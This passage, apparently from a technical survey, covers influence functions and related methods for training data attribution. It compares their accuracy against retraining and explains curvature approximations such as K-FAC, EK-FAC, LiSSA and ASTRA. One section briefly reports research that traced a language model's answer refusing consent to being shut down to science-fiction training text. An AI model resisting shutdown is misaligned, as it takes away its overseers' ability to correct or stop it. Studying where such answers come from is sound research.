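The assumption of a small change may seem safe when the dataset has a billion documents. But removal can be a large change for the parameters that depend on one document. Suppose that only one document affects a parameter θ, with loss (θ − 1)²/2, and that training also applies weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters, here 0.01 × θ²/2. If the document has weight w, the optimum is

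θ* = w/(w + 0.01)

θ* is 0.990 with the document at full weight, 0.980 at half weight, and 0 without the document. The influence function uses the slope at w = 1 and predicts that removing the document would lower θ* by 0.0098, about a hundredth of the true drop. The model fits the document so well that the document's gradient is almost zero, even though the model would have learned none of its content without it. An exact metagradient makes the same error here because it also measures the slope at full weight.

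### The two-step run at its endpoint

The two-step run ended at θ = 1.75. The losses of a and b each have a second derivative of 1, so H = 2. At the endpoint, a's gradient is 0.75 and the query's gradient is −0.25. The estimated removal effect of a is

−0.25 × ½ × 0.75 = −0.094

The true effect is +0.094, so the estimate has the wrong sign. The formula describes a converged model. At the optimum, θ = 2, item a pulls θ down towards 1 and item b pulls it up towards 3, so removing a should raise θ. But the actual run started at θ = 0, where both items pulled θ up, so removing a left θ lower, at 1.5.

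The formula also does not account for training order. If training uses b before a, the run ends at 1.25 and the estimate happens to be −0.094 again. The true effect is now −0.156, so the estimate has the correct sign this time.

This example exaggerates the problem because two steps leave the model far from converged and still dependent on its starting point, and removing one of two items takes away half the data. If the dataset instead held 500 copies of each item and training converged to θ = 2, the formula would predict that removing one copy of a moves the optimum to 2.001. The actual value would be 2.001001.

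### The charge of fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how accurate the estimates remain as networks grow. They began with a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the measured effects of removing training examples was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also reduced it. Since the Hessian was exact, errors in approximating it can't explain these results.

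They then tested image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. For each network they chose the test images with the highest and the median loss, and measured the effects of removing the 40 training images with the highest influence scores. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, ordered roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
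|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With 40 images, a correlation must exceed about 0.31 to be distinguishable from chance, so several of these results are compatible with no relationship. The correlation also varied widely with the choice of query, from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images in the small MNIST network.

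Weight decay didn't help consistently. For the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, training ResNet-18 without weight decay raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.69. Basu and colleagues partly attribute the failures to higher curvature in deeper networks, which makes a first-order estimate less accurate. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and considered the reason for the fragility still unclear.

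The measured effects also have weaknesses. To save computation, in most tests Basu and colleagues removed an item and continued training from the trained parameters instead of retraining from scratch. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, they continued for 6% of the original number of steps. If the model hasn't converged, this measures the effect of extra training as well as the effect of removal.

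In their largest experiment, which used a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. When the researchers continued training for the same two passes without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

### Five gaps

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, answered the charge by breaking the disagreement into parts. (Bae later led the work on SOURCE.) They changed the retraining procedure one feature at a time until it matched the influence-function calculation, and measured how much the model's outputs changed at each stage:

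1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting values and continuing from the trained parameters, both without the item.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with one that the trained parameters already minimise, so that continued training no longer improves the model for unrelated reasons.
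4. The linearization error comes from replacing the resulting change in the parameters with a first-order estimate.
5. The solver error comes from computing the product with the inverse matrix only approximately.

For each model, they removed 20 random training items one at a time. They measured each gap as the average distance between two models' outputs on the training data. Output scales differ across models, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row.

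| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Image-compression network, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
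| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer language model | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Warm start, proximity and non-convergence account for almost all of the total discrepancy in every neural network tested. Bae and colleagues call these "gaps" rather than "errors" because they are differences between questions about what removing data means. Only linearization and the solver make the answer to a given question less accurate, and their contributions were usually tiny.

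The language model is a partial exception, because linearization and solver error make up about 5% of its total, far more than in the other models. This model had only two layers and was trained for ten passes over a small collection of text, so the result is weak evidence of how large these errors would be in a current model.

Bae and colleagues also tested variations of one small network trained on MNIST. Training for longer reduced the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduced all five components. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearization error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth.

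### The question that influence functions answer

After the changes for warm start, proximity and non-convergence, what remains is a well-defined optimisation problem. Bae and colleagues call its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the trained parameters, N the number of training items, and yⱼ(θ) the model's output on item j. The PBRF for removing item i is the θ that minimises

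(1/N) Σ D(yⱼ(θ), yⱼ(θˢ)) − (1/N) ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on the item to be removed. The third keeps the parameters close to their trained values. The PBRF therefore describes how the finished model would change if it got worse at one item while its other predictions and its parameters stayed nearly the same.

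D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output y lies above the tangent line at the old output yˢ:

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

For the squared-error loss used in the two-step run, this is (y − yˢ)²/2, which depends only on the distance from the old output and not on the training target. Without the second term, the trained parameters are already the best solution, even if training had not converged.

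Differentiating this problem as before gives the damped influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix G in place of H:

Δ({i}) ≈ (1/N) ∇φ(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θˢ)

The factor 1/N appears because G is now an average over the N items instead of a sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that G + λI is always invertible if the loss is convex in the model's outputs, as common losses are. The original derivation was valid only if the Hessian was invertible.

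Bae and colleagues used a tenth of MNIST to compare influence estimates with the results of three procedures for removing an item. The table gives rank correlations for the change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing without the item | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
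| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates match the PBRF well in most of these networks but have no detectable relationship with the results of retraining from scratch. The researchers conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question, rather than being fragile. Some agreement is expected, because the researchers built the PBRF by adding the formula's own simplifications to the retraining problem. But the agreement shows that the calculation works, and the PBRF can be used to test improvements to the calculation without retraining from scratch.

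The near-zero correlations in the first column may also overstate the failure. They come from removing single items in individual runs, where noise can hide an effect that a method predicts well on average (see the earlier section on retraining). Influence functions did moderately well in the FashionMNIST tests of SOURCE, which removed half the data at a time and averaged the results of retraining.

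### Whether users are asking that question

The PBRF is good enough for finding wrong labels. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of their MNIST training images, then used the PBRF to rank all the images by how much removing each one would affect the loss on that same image. Inspecting the top 20% uncovered more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did about as well. The ranking only has to put suspicious items near the top, because a developer can check each label by hand.

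The PBRF also suits someone planning a small correction to an existing model. Its terms that keep the outputs and parameters close to their current values match the goal of a developer who wants to weaken what the model learned from one document without disturbing the rest.

These methods don't suit a publisher who asks whether a chatbot would have given the same answer without the publisher's articles. A model trained without those articles could have ended up with very different parameters, and nothing would have kept its other predictions the same. In the two-step run, the PBRF holds the output near 1.75 and pushes it away from example a's target of 1, so θ rises, but the real model trained without example a has a lower θ. Someone choosing data for the next model faces the same mismatch, because that model will start from new random values.

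Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions don't need exact leave-one-out results. That seems right for cleaning a dataset. But agreement with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) isn't evidence for a claim about what caused a model's behaviour, which needs support from retraining.

### Influence functions as the limit of unrolling

Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend a closer connection with retraining. Their distributional data attribution treats training as a random draw from the models that a dataset can produce. It aims to predict how removing an item changes the distribution of query values across training runs. The change can be measured as a shift in the mean, a change in the variance, or a distance between the two distributions. The ordinary LDS compares means, so they propose versions that use the other measures.

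One argument for influence functions starts from the earlier SGD recursion for r, the rate at which the parameters change as an item's weight falls. Each step multiplies r by I − ηₜHₜ and adds ηₜgₜ. If training has settled near a minimum, so that the Hessian and the item's gradient have stable averages H and g, then r stops changing on average when Hr = g. Solving for r gives the influence function, H⁻¹g.

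The two-step run is the start of this process. After one pass over a and b, r is −0.25. After a second pass it is +0.125, which already has the sign the influence function predicts. If training continues with a learning rate that shrinks slowly enough, r approaches 0.5, the formula's value at the optimum.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version for SGD runs that converge to a local minimum, even if the loss isn't convex or has more than one minimum. Each run's derivative approaches the influence function at that run's endpoint, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. Researchers can therefore train several models on the full data, shift each by its influence function, and use the results as an approximate sample of models trained without the item.

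The theorem still has demanding conditions:

- The learning rates must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.
- The item's gradient must have no component along the flat directions.
- The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian must not come arbitrarily close to zero.
- Training without minibatch noise must approach the minima fast enough.

If a run instead approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some direction, the paper predicts that the derivative will grow without limit.

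A test of the theorem used the small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between unrolling's predictions and those of influence functions rose to about 90% late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The flat-direction component, which influence functions leave out, barely affected the queries. A separate experiment on MNIST used influence functions to choose training images whose removal would make a query vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

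A second theorem replaces the training steps with the assumption that the final parameters are random, with probability proportional to exp(−βL), so those with a lower loss L are more likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates where the loss is lowest. In that limit, shifting each model by its influence function is the small shift that best turns the original distribution into the one for a slightly lower weight on the item. "Best" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

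These results don't require a single optimum, but they still require convergence and a small change in weight. A language model's training stops after a fixed number of steps, perhaps long before the derivative has settled in directions of low curvature. We also can't infer from the concrete network how quickly the derivative would settle in a model with billions of parameters. The theorems explain why influence functions can predict average results in a nonconvex model, but don't guarantee that influence functions will do so for a particular language model.

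### Further training as the standard

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, give up on recovering what an item contributed during the original run. With only the final model, they argue, one can instead measure how sensitive that model is to the item now. Their standard is to train the model further, once on the full data and once without the item, and compare:

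aᵢ = E[φ(after further training without i) − φ(after further training on all the data)]

The subtraction removes the effect of extra training, which had distorted the ImageNet experiment. E is the average over random data orders. Bae and colleagues had already tried the same subtraction without averaging. On four datasets, the result's rank correlation with influence estimates was between 0.52 and 0.75, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 when they only continued training without the item.

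Several existing methods approximate this standard. If the further training is short enough, one can replace the training loss with its gradient at the final parameters and a penalty on the distance moved. The score is then proportional to ∇φ · ∇ℓᵢ, which is TracInCP with only the last checkpoint. Including the curvature gives the damped influence function. With very strong damping, the two methods produce the same ranking.

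Wei and colleagues also derived a correction for models that haven't converged. Roughly, it evaluates the item's gradient at the point that further training on all the data would reach, instead of at the final parameters. For item a in the two-step run, that point is θ = 2 rather than 1.75, which raises the predicted shift from 0.375 to 0.5. They left the correction out of their main experiments to match existing methods.

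They compared eight methods against further training on six datasets. They used small networks for four tables of numbers, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10, and the language model BERT for a set of film-review sentences. They left out 100 training items one at a time for each table, and 50 for each of the other two datasets. They repeated each removal with 100 data orders, for a total of 10,000 continuations per table and 5,000 for each of the other datasets. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional.

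Gradient dot products agreed well with short continuations on some datasets, but the agreement fell as training went on. Agreement for influence functions computed with standard iterative solvers held steady or improved, but it never matched the best that the simpler dot products reached early on. Wei and colleagues found this surprising, since researchers who test against retraining usually consider influence functions the stronger method. Every method did much worse on the images and sentences, which used the larger models, than on the tables.

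Averaging the results of further training over different data orders brought them closer to the estimates in every case, and 10 to 20 orders gave most of the improvement. This fits the view that noise explains part of the earlier disagreement. But even with 100 orders, the approximations for BERT and ResNet-9 remained poor.

The ranking of methods also depends on how long the further training lasts. Dot products do better when it is short, and influence functions do better when it is longer. The natural length for retraining from scratch is that of the original run. Further training has no such reference point, and Wei and colleagues leave open how long it should last.

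## Approximating the curvature matrix

Computing an influence function requires multiplying a gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix, which has one row and one column for each parameter. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a language model with 52 billion parameters. The full Hessian of such a model has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries and, at four bytes each, would fill 11 billion terabytes.

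In practice, researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, add damping, treat the layers as independent, and then split each layer's matrix into two small factors. The resulting matrix is much simpler, but every substitution discards some information about how the parameters interact.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The parameters affect the loss through the network's outputs y, so the Hessian splits into two parts:

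H = G + R, with G = E[Jᵀ H_y J] and R = E[Σ (∂ℓ/∂yₖ) ∇²yₖ]

E is the average over the training data, and the sum runs over the outputs k. J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and H_y contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Hessian the loss would have if the model's outputs were linear in its parameters. Using G discards R, which comes from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters.

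Suppose a model has one parameter, its output is θ², and its loss is (θ² − 1)²/2. At θ = 0.5, G is 1 and R is −1.5, so the true curvature H is −0.5. At θ = 1, the model fits the data exactly, so R is zero and both H and G equal 4. G is never negative here, which makes it easier to invert, but it can be badly wrong when the model fits poorly.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) describes when the substitution is safe. R is small when the model fits nearly every training item, and in very wide networks, whose outputs stay close to linear in the parameters during training. In networks with piecewise-linear functions, R is zero within each layer but not between layers.

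For language models, G also equals the average of a gradient multiplied by its own transpose, provided the program samples each target token from the model's predictions. Using the actual next token from the training text is simpler but gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which Grosse and colleagues consider less suitable. For example, if a two-class classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, but the squared gradient for the actual label is only 0.01² = 0.0001. Some methods use the empirical Fisher despite this error because it is convenient. *LoRIF*, for example, builds its curvature matrix from the training gradients.

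### Damping and separate layers

Damping adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix, many of which are at or near zero. The inverse then scales every direction whose eigenvalue is much smaller than λ by about 1/λ, so the differences in curvature between these directions are lost.

The next substitution keeps only the interactions between parameters in the same layer. The program can then invert each layer's block separately, and in a model with 100 layers of equal size, the number of matrix entries falls by a factor of 100.

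Treating each layer separately ignores how layers can reinforce or cancel each other's effects. Suppose a network has one weight in each of two layers, its output is w₂w₁x, and its loss is half the squared error. Both weights and the input x are 1. Raising one weight slightly and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output almost unchanged, so the curvature matrix G has a curvature of 0 in that direction. When both weights rise by the same amount, the curvature is 2. Ignoring the interaction between the layers gives an estimate of 1 in both directions.

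Hong and colleagues cite theoretical work in which interactions between blocks become relatively small as the number of possible outputs grows. That would suit language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens. But the theory covers linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation, so it may not hold for deep trained networks.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The block for a single layer can still be far too large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its block has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries.

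K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, relies on the structure that makes In-Run Data Shapley fast: a weight's gradient is an input x times an output derivative d. For a weight from input j to output i and another from input l to output k, the entry in the block is the average of a product of four numbers. K-FAC replaces it with a product of two averages:

E[xⱼxₗdᵢdₖ] ≈ E[xⱼxₗ] · E[dᵢdₖ]

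The input averages form a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix A, and the derivative averages form a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix S. Together they have about 285 million entries, which take up 1.1 GB at four bytes each. Without damping, multiplying a vector by the inverse of the whole block requires only the inverses of these two matrices. If V is the vector arranged in the shape of the layer's weights, the result is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

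K-FAC treats the inputs and the derivatives as independent. Suppose an input and a derivative are each 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. K-FAC estimates the curvature for the weight between them as 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The true value is 0.5 if they are always 1 together and 0 if they are never 1 together.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, removes part of this error. It keeps the eigenvectors of the K-FAC matrix, which are 67 million directions in the space of the layer's weights. K-FAC estimates the curvature in each direction as an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC instead measures the average squared gradient in that direction, with targets sampled from the model as before. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured value. But correcting the eigenvalues doesn't recover the missing interactions if the true block has different eigenvectors.

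The measured values add another 67 million numbers, bringing the total to 352 million, or 5.25 times the number of weights in the layer. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by dividing each layer into smaller blocks and ignoring the interactions between them.

Text creates a further problem because a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a sequence. If the tokens' gradients were independent with an average of zero, the expected square of the sum over 512 tokens would be 512 times that of a single token. If they were identical, it would be 512² = 262,144 times as large. Real text lies in between, and Grosse and colleagues suggest that tokens' gradients are more correlated in directions related to a document's topic than in directions related to grammar. They fitted A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues with the full sums.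 This corrects the scale in each direction but not the directions.

### Solving by iteration

A program can also find x = (G + λI)⁻¹v, where v is the query's gradient, without storing any matrix. It starts with a guess for x and improves it by repeatedly multiplying G by a vector. Each multiplication takes at least as much computation as a gradient does, but needs little memory.

The conjugate gradient method is a standard way to solve equations of this form. It chooses each search direction so that a new step doesn't undo the progress of earlier ones. The method works poorly with noisy matrix-vector products from minibatches, so every step would require a pass through the whole dataset.

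LiSSA tolerates minibatches, which is why Koh and Liang chose it for deep learning. Each step updates the guess by

x ← x + α[v − (G̃ + λI)x]

where G̃ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of a random minibatch and α is a step size. In a direction with damped curvature s, each step multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − αs. To keep the process stable, α has to be less than one divided by the largest damped curvature. If that is 100, α can be at most about 0.01. Reducing the error to 1% then takes about 460 steps in a direction where s = 1, and 4,600 where s = 0.1. The program has to repeat all this for each new query.

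A less obvious drawback of stopping early, after J steps, is that it has roughly the same effect as raising the damping from λ to λ + 1/(αJ). With α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the extra damping is 0.1. SOURCE's damping constant, 1/(ηK), has the same form because K steps of SGD shrink an effect in the same way.

ASTRA, introduced in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, uses EK-FAC to speed up the iteration. Let P be the EK-FAC matrix. The update becomes

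x ← x + α(P + λI)⁻¹[v − (G̃ + λI)x]

Starting from x = 0 with α = 1, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct the errors from treating layers as independent and splitting them into factors. Because P already has roughly the right scale in each direction, flat directions no longer take thousands of steps. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. It was also easier to tune than LiSSA, since its best step size was the same in all four settings compared, while LiSSA's ranged from 0.01 to 1.

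More accurate solutions also improved the attribution scores. To measure LDS, the researchers retrained models on random halves of seven datasets, and ASTRA scored higher than EK-FAC in almost every case. Both methods used the same damping, so the gain came from the more accurate solutions. ASTRA's LDS was about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging attribution scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was for a ResNet-9 trained on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, where averaging gave an LDS of 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions to handle this network's convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image.

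These results suggest that poor tuning or too few steps could explain at least part of the earlier failures of influence functions computed with LiSSA. In some public comparisons, their scores were less accurate than plain dot products of gradients, even though LiSSA makes fewer approximations than EK-FAC.

### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

Before Grosse and colleagues' study, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. The Anthropic-led team used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was the log-probability of a chosen answer to a prompt, such as a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. The team fitted EK-FAC once per model, multiplied each query's gradient by the approximate inverse of the curvature matrix, and took dot products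 of the result with the gradients of 512-token training sequences.

To reduce computation, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* measured influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. It treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. It also scored only part of the training data, either a shortlist of texts that shared words with the query or at least 10 million unfiltered sequences. With EK-FAC, the inverse takes little compute, but searching the whole training set would still require a gradient for every sequence, which the paper estimates would take as much compute as pretraining.

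For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training sequences for the shutdown query shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a passage of science fiction in which a crew prepares to leave behind the computer Hal. On other queries, too, the top sequences for larger models were more closely related to the query in theme. However, influence fell almost to zero when a training sequence contained the key phrases in reverse order.

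The team tested their scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the local problem from the previous section, because retraining would have taken too much compute. They used small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, with 500 training items per test. EK-FAC scores correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA scores did, and both correlated better than gradient dot products. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries.

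This is good evidence that EK-FAC can replace the slower solver, but it leaves a lot untested:

- The three larger models had no such check.
- Even for the 810-million-parameter model, the PBRF was itself an approximation, found with many steps of Adam.
- The PBRF's own first-order solution contains G + λI, so the test can't detect errors from replacing the Hessian with G or from adding damping.
- Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the test doesn't show that the scores have the right size.

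The last point affects the study's conclusion that the model learned its answers to eight queries from many sequences together. The team inferred this from the scores they plotted for those queries, where scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence should multiply the answer's probability by e, or about 2.7. The conclusion may well be right, but an influence function can greatly understate the effect of removing a document that the model has fitted closely, as the weight-decay example in the previous section showed.

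High-scoring sequences also often seemed unrelated to the query when nearly all of their influence came from a handful of tokens. The team marked these cases as spurious but left open whether they were errors of the algorithm or real effects, which only retraining could settle.

### Which substitution hurts most

Hong and colleagues measured the damage from each substitution on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For every setting, they retrained the network about 5,000 times, using 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data, and compared the results with scores from five curvature matrices. The LDS was generally highest with the Hessian, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix with each layer treated separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

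They also measured how far each matrix was from acting as a true inverse of the Hessian. The table gives each substitution's share of the total error and of the total fall in LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC. The network had eight layers of 16 units and trained for 10, 100 or 1,000 passes over the data.

| Substitution | 10 passes: error | 10 passes: LDS loss | 100 passes: error | 100 passes: LDS loss | 1,000 passes: error | 1,000 passes: LDS loss |
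|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 3% | 19% | 0% | 5% |
| Separate layers | 7% | 13% | 13% | 26% | 8% | 47% |
| Factors with corrected eigenvalues (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% | 27% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| Uncorrected eigenvalues (K-FAC) | 60% | 18% | 58% | 24% | 41% | 39% |

A substitution that adds little error to the matrix can still cause most of the LDS loss. After 10 passes, using the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 4% of the matrix error but 72% of the LDS loss. One would expect R to matter at this stage because the model doesn't yet fit its data. After 1,000 passes, using the Gauss-Newton matrix caused almost no LDS loss, and the gaps between all the methods had narrowed. Treating layers separately caused 47% of the LDS loss at that point, but the total loss was smaller.

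The share of the LDS loss caused by treating layers as independent also depended on the network's depth, and less on its width. With 100 passes, that share was 9% at depth 1, 25% at depth 4 and 26% at depth 8.

According to the paper's abstract, K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues account for most of both the error and the influence loss. The paper's tables support this for the error in most settings, but not for the influence loss as measured by LDS, where the eigenvalues never accounted for more than 46%. Correcting them is still worthwhile because it takes little computation compared with the alternatives.

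How far these results apply to language models is uncertain. Language models usually stop training well before convergence, which could make the Gauss-Newton approximation more harmful, but they are also much wider, which could make it less harmful. Hong and colleagues didn't test transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models. Instead of damping, they discarded every direction with a curvature below 10⁻⁴, and they didn't test other thresholds. ASTRA's results on GPT-2 and larger image networks support the general conclusion that better curvature approximations give better scores. But ASTRA keeps the Gauss-Newton matrix, so its results don't measure how much using that matrix in place of the Hessian worsens the scores.

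### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that inverting the Hessian is the wrong goal, because a deep network's loss has flat directions and so its Hessian has no inverse. For example, if a network with output w₂w₁x fits best when the product of its weights is 1, then (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and infinitely many other pairs of weights give the same lowest loss.

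Their method looks at a cloud of models around the checkpoint θˢ. Each set of parameters θ has a probability proportional to

exp(−Σ ℓⱼ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²)

so models with a low training loss that stay near the checkpoint are the most likely. The constant γ sets how tightly the cloud surrounds the checkpoint. Now give item i a weight wᵢ, and ask how the average query over the cloud changes with that weight. Differentiating the average gives

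dE[φ]/dwᵢ = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

The estimated removal effect is therefore the covariance between the item's loss and the query. If nearby models that do badly on the item also tend to do badly on the query, the item probably helped.

When the loss is close to quadratic, the main term of this covariance is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping. The covariance also includes effects that depend on higher derivatives. For example, the two losses from the two-step run, (θ − 1)²/2 and (θ − 3)²/2, have their joint optimum at θ = 2. The query (θ − 2)²/2 has zero slope there, so the influence function gives a removal effect of 0 for item a. With γ = 0, the covariance is 0.125. Removing a moves the optimum to 3 and raises the query by 0.5, so the Bayesian estimate has the right sign but is too small.

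Kreer and colleagues sample the cloud with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with a pull back towards the checkpoint and random noise added at each step. They record the losses on all the training items and queries under consideration after each step, and compute the covariances at the end. The method works with any differentiable network and can give a score for every pair of tokens. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, for example, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

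On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-9, the method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC. It did somewhat better when the set of images being scored was small and slightly worse when the set was large. Results varied a lot between seeds. The paper's LDS formula ranks the queries within each retrained model, whereas the usual version ranks the retrained models for each query, so the figures aren't comparable with those from other studies.

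It did worse on a language model. The team fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, on Wikipedia text:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.198 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 |

The Bayesian score is the best from a wide search over settings, which Kreer and colleagues say they ran because a language model's cloud is hard to sample from. EK-FAC barely beat the dot product, so in this test the curvature matrix added little.

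Which method is faster depends on how many items are scored. On the ResNet-9, EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest language models tested, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster. However, it scored only 400 sequences for 18 queries, while EK-FAC first had to fit its factors to a million texts. EK-FAC would be faster for scoring a full training set. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so recording every document's loss at 2,000 sampled points, as the Bayesian method would require, would take as much computation as about 670 training runs.

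### Choosing the damping

The value of λ can change which documents rank highest. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in another. Document X affects the query only through the first direction, where the product of its gradient and the query's is 1. Document Y affects the query only through the second, where the product is 0.01.

| Damping λ | Score of X | Score of Y |
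|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.0 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.001 |

Y seems far more important than X when there is little damping, but more damping reverses their order. The right amount of damping depends on how far training moved the model in the flat direction.

The ASTRA experiments set λ with SOURCE's formula, which takes this into account. For a small network trained on FashionMNIST for 20 passes, λ was 0.0052. For the same architecture trained for three passes at a third of the learning rate, it was 0.10, about 20 times as large.

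That formula requires the training records. Grosse and colleagues instead set λ in each layer to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. Unlike a fixed λ, this value adapts to the scale of the loss. Summing the loss over the 512 tokens of a sequence instead of averaging it multiplies every eigenvalue by 512, so a fixed λ would have a much weaker effect. But the factor of a tenth is a convention, and the rule has no term for how long the model trained.

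Bayesian influence functions have the same problem, because γ plays the same role as damping. Kreer and colleagues used values of γ from 300 to 50,000 in different experiments and say there is no rigorous way to choose one yet. They also set EK-FAC's damping to 10⁻⁸ in their image experiments, which is small enough to risk amplifying errors in flat directions, so EK-FAC might have done better with another value.

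Very strong damping gives the same ranking as plain gradient dot products, so a user can check for it by computing both. If the two rankings are almost the same, the curvature matrix isn't contributing anything. Damping this strong can greatly reduce accuracy. In the ASTRA experiments, keeping only the high-curvature directions substantially lowered the LDS on two image tasks, so the flat directions that heavy damping suppresses contain useful information.

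Too little damping makes the scores unstable. The estimated curvature in very flat directions is mostly error, and dividing by it produces huge scores that shift sharply with small changes in λ or in the data used to fit the matrix. With LiSSA, the scores also keep changing as the number of steps increases, because the flattest directions haven't converged.

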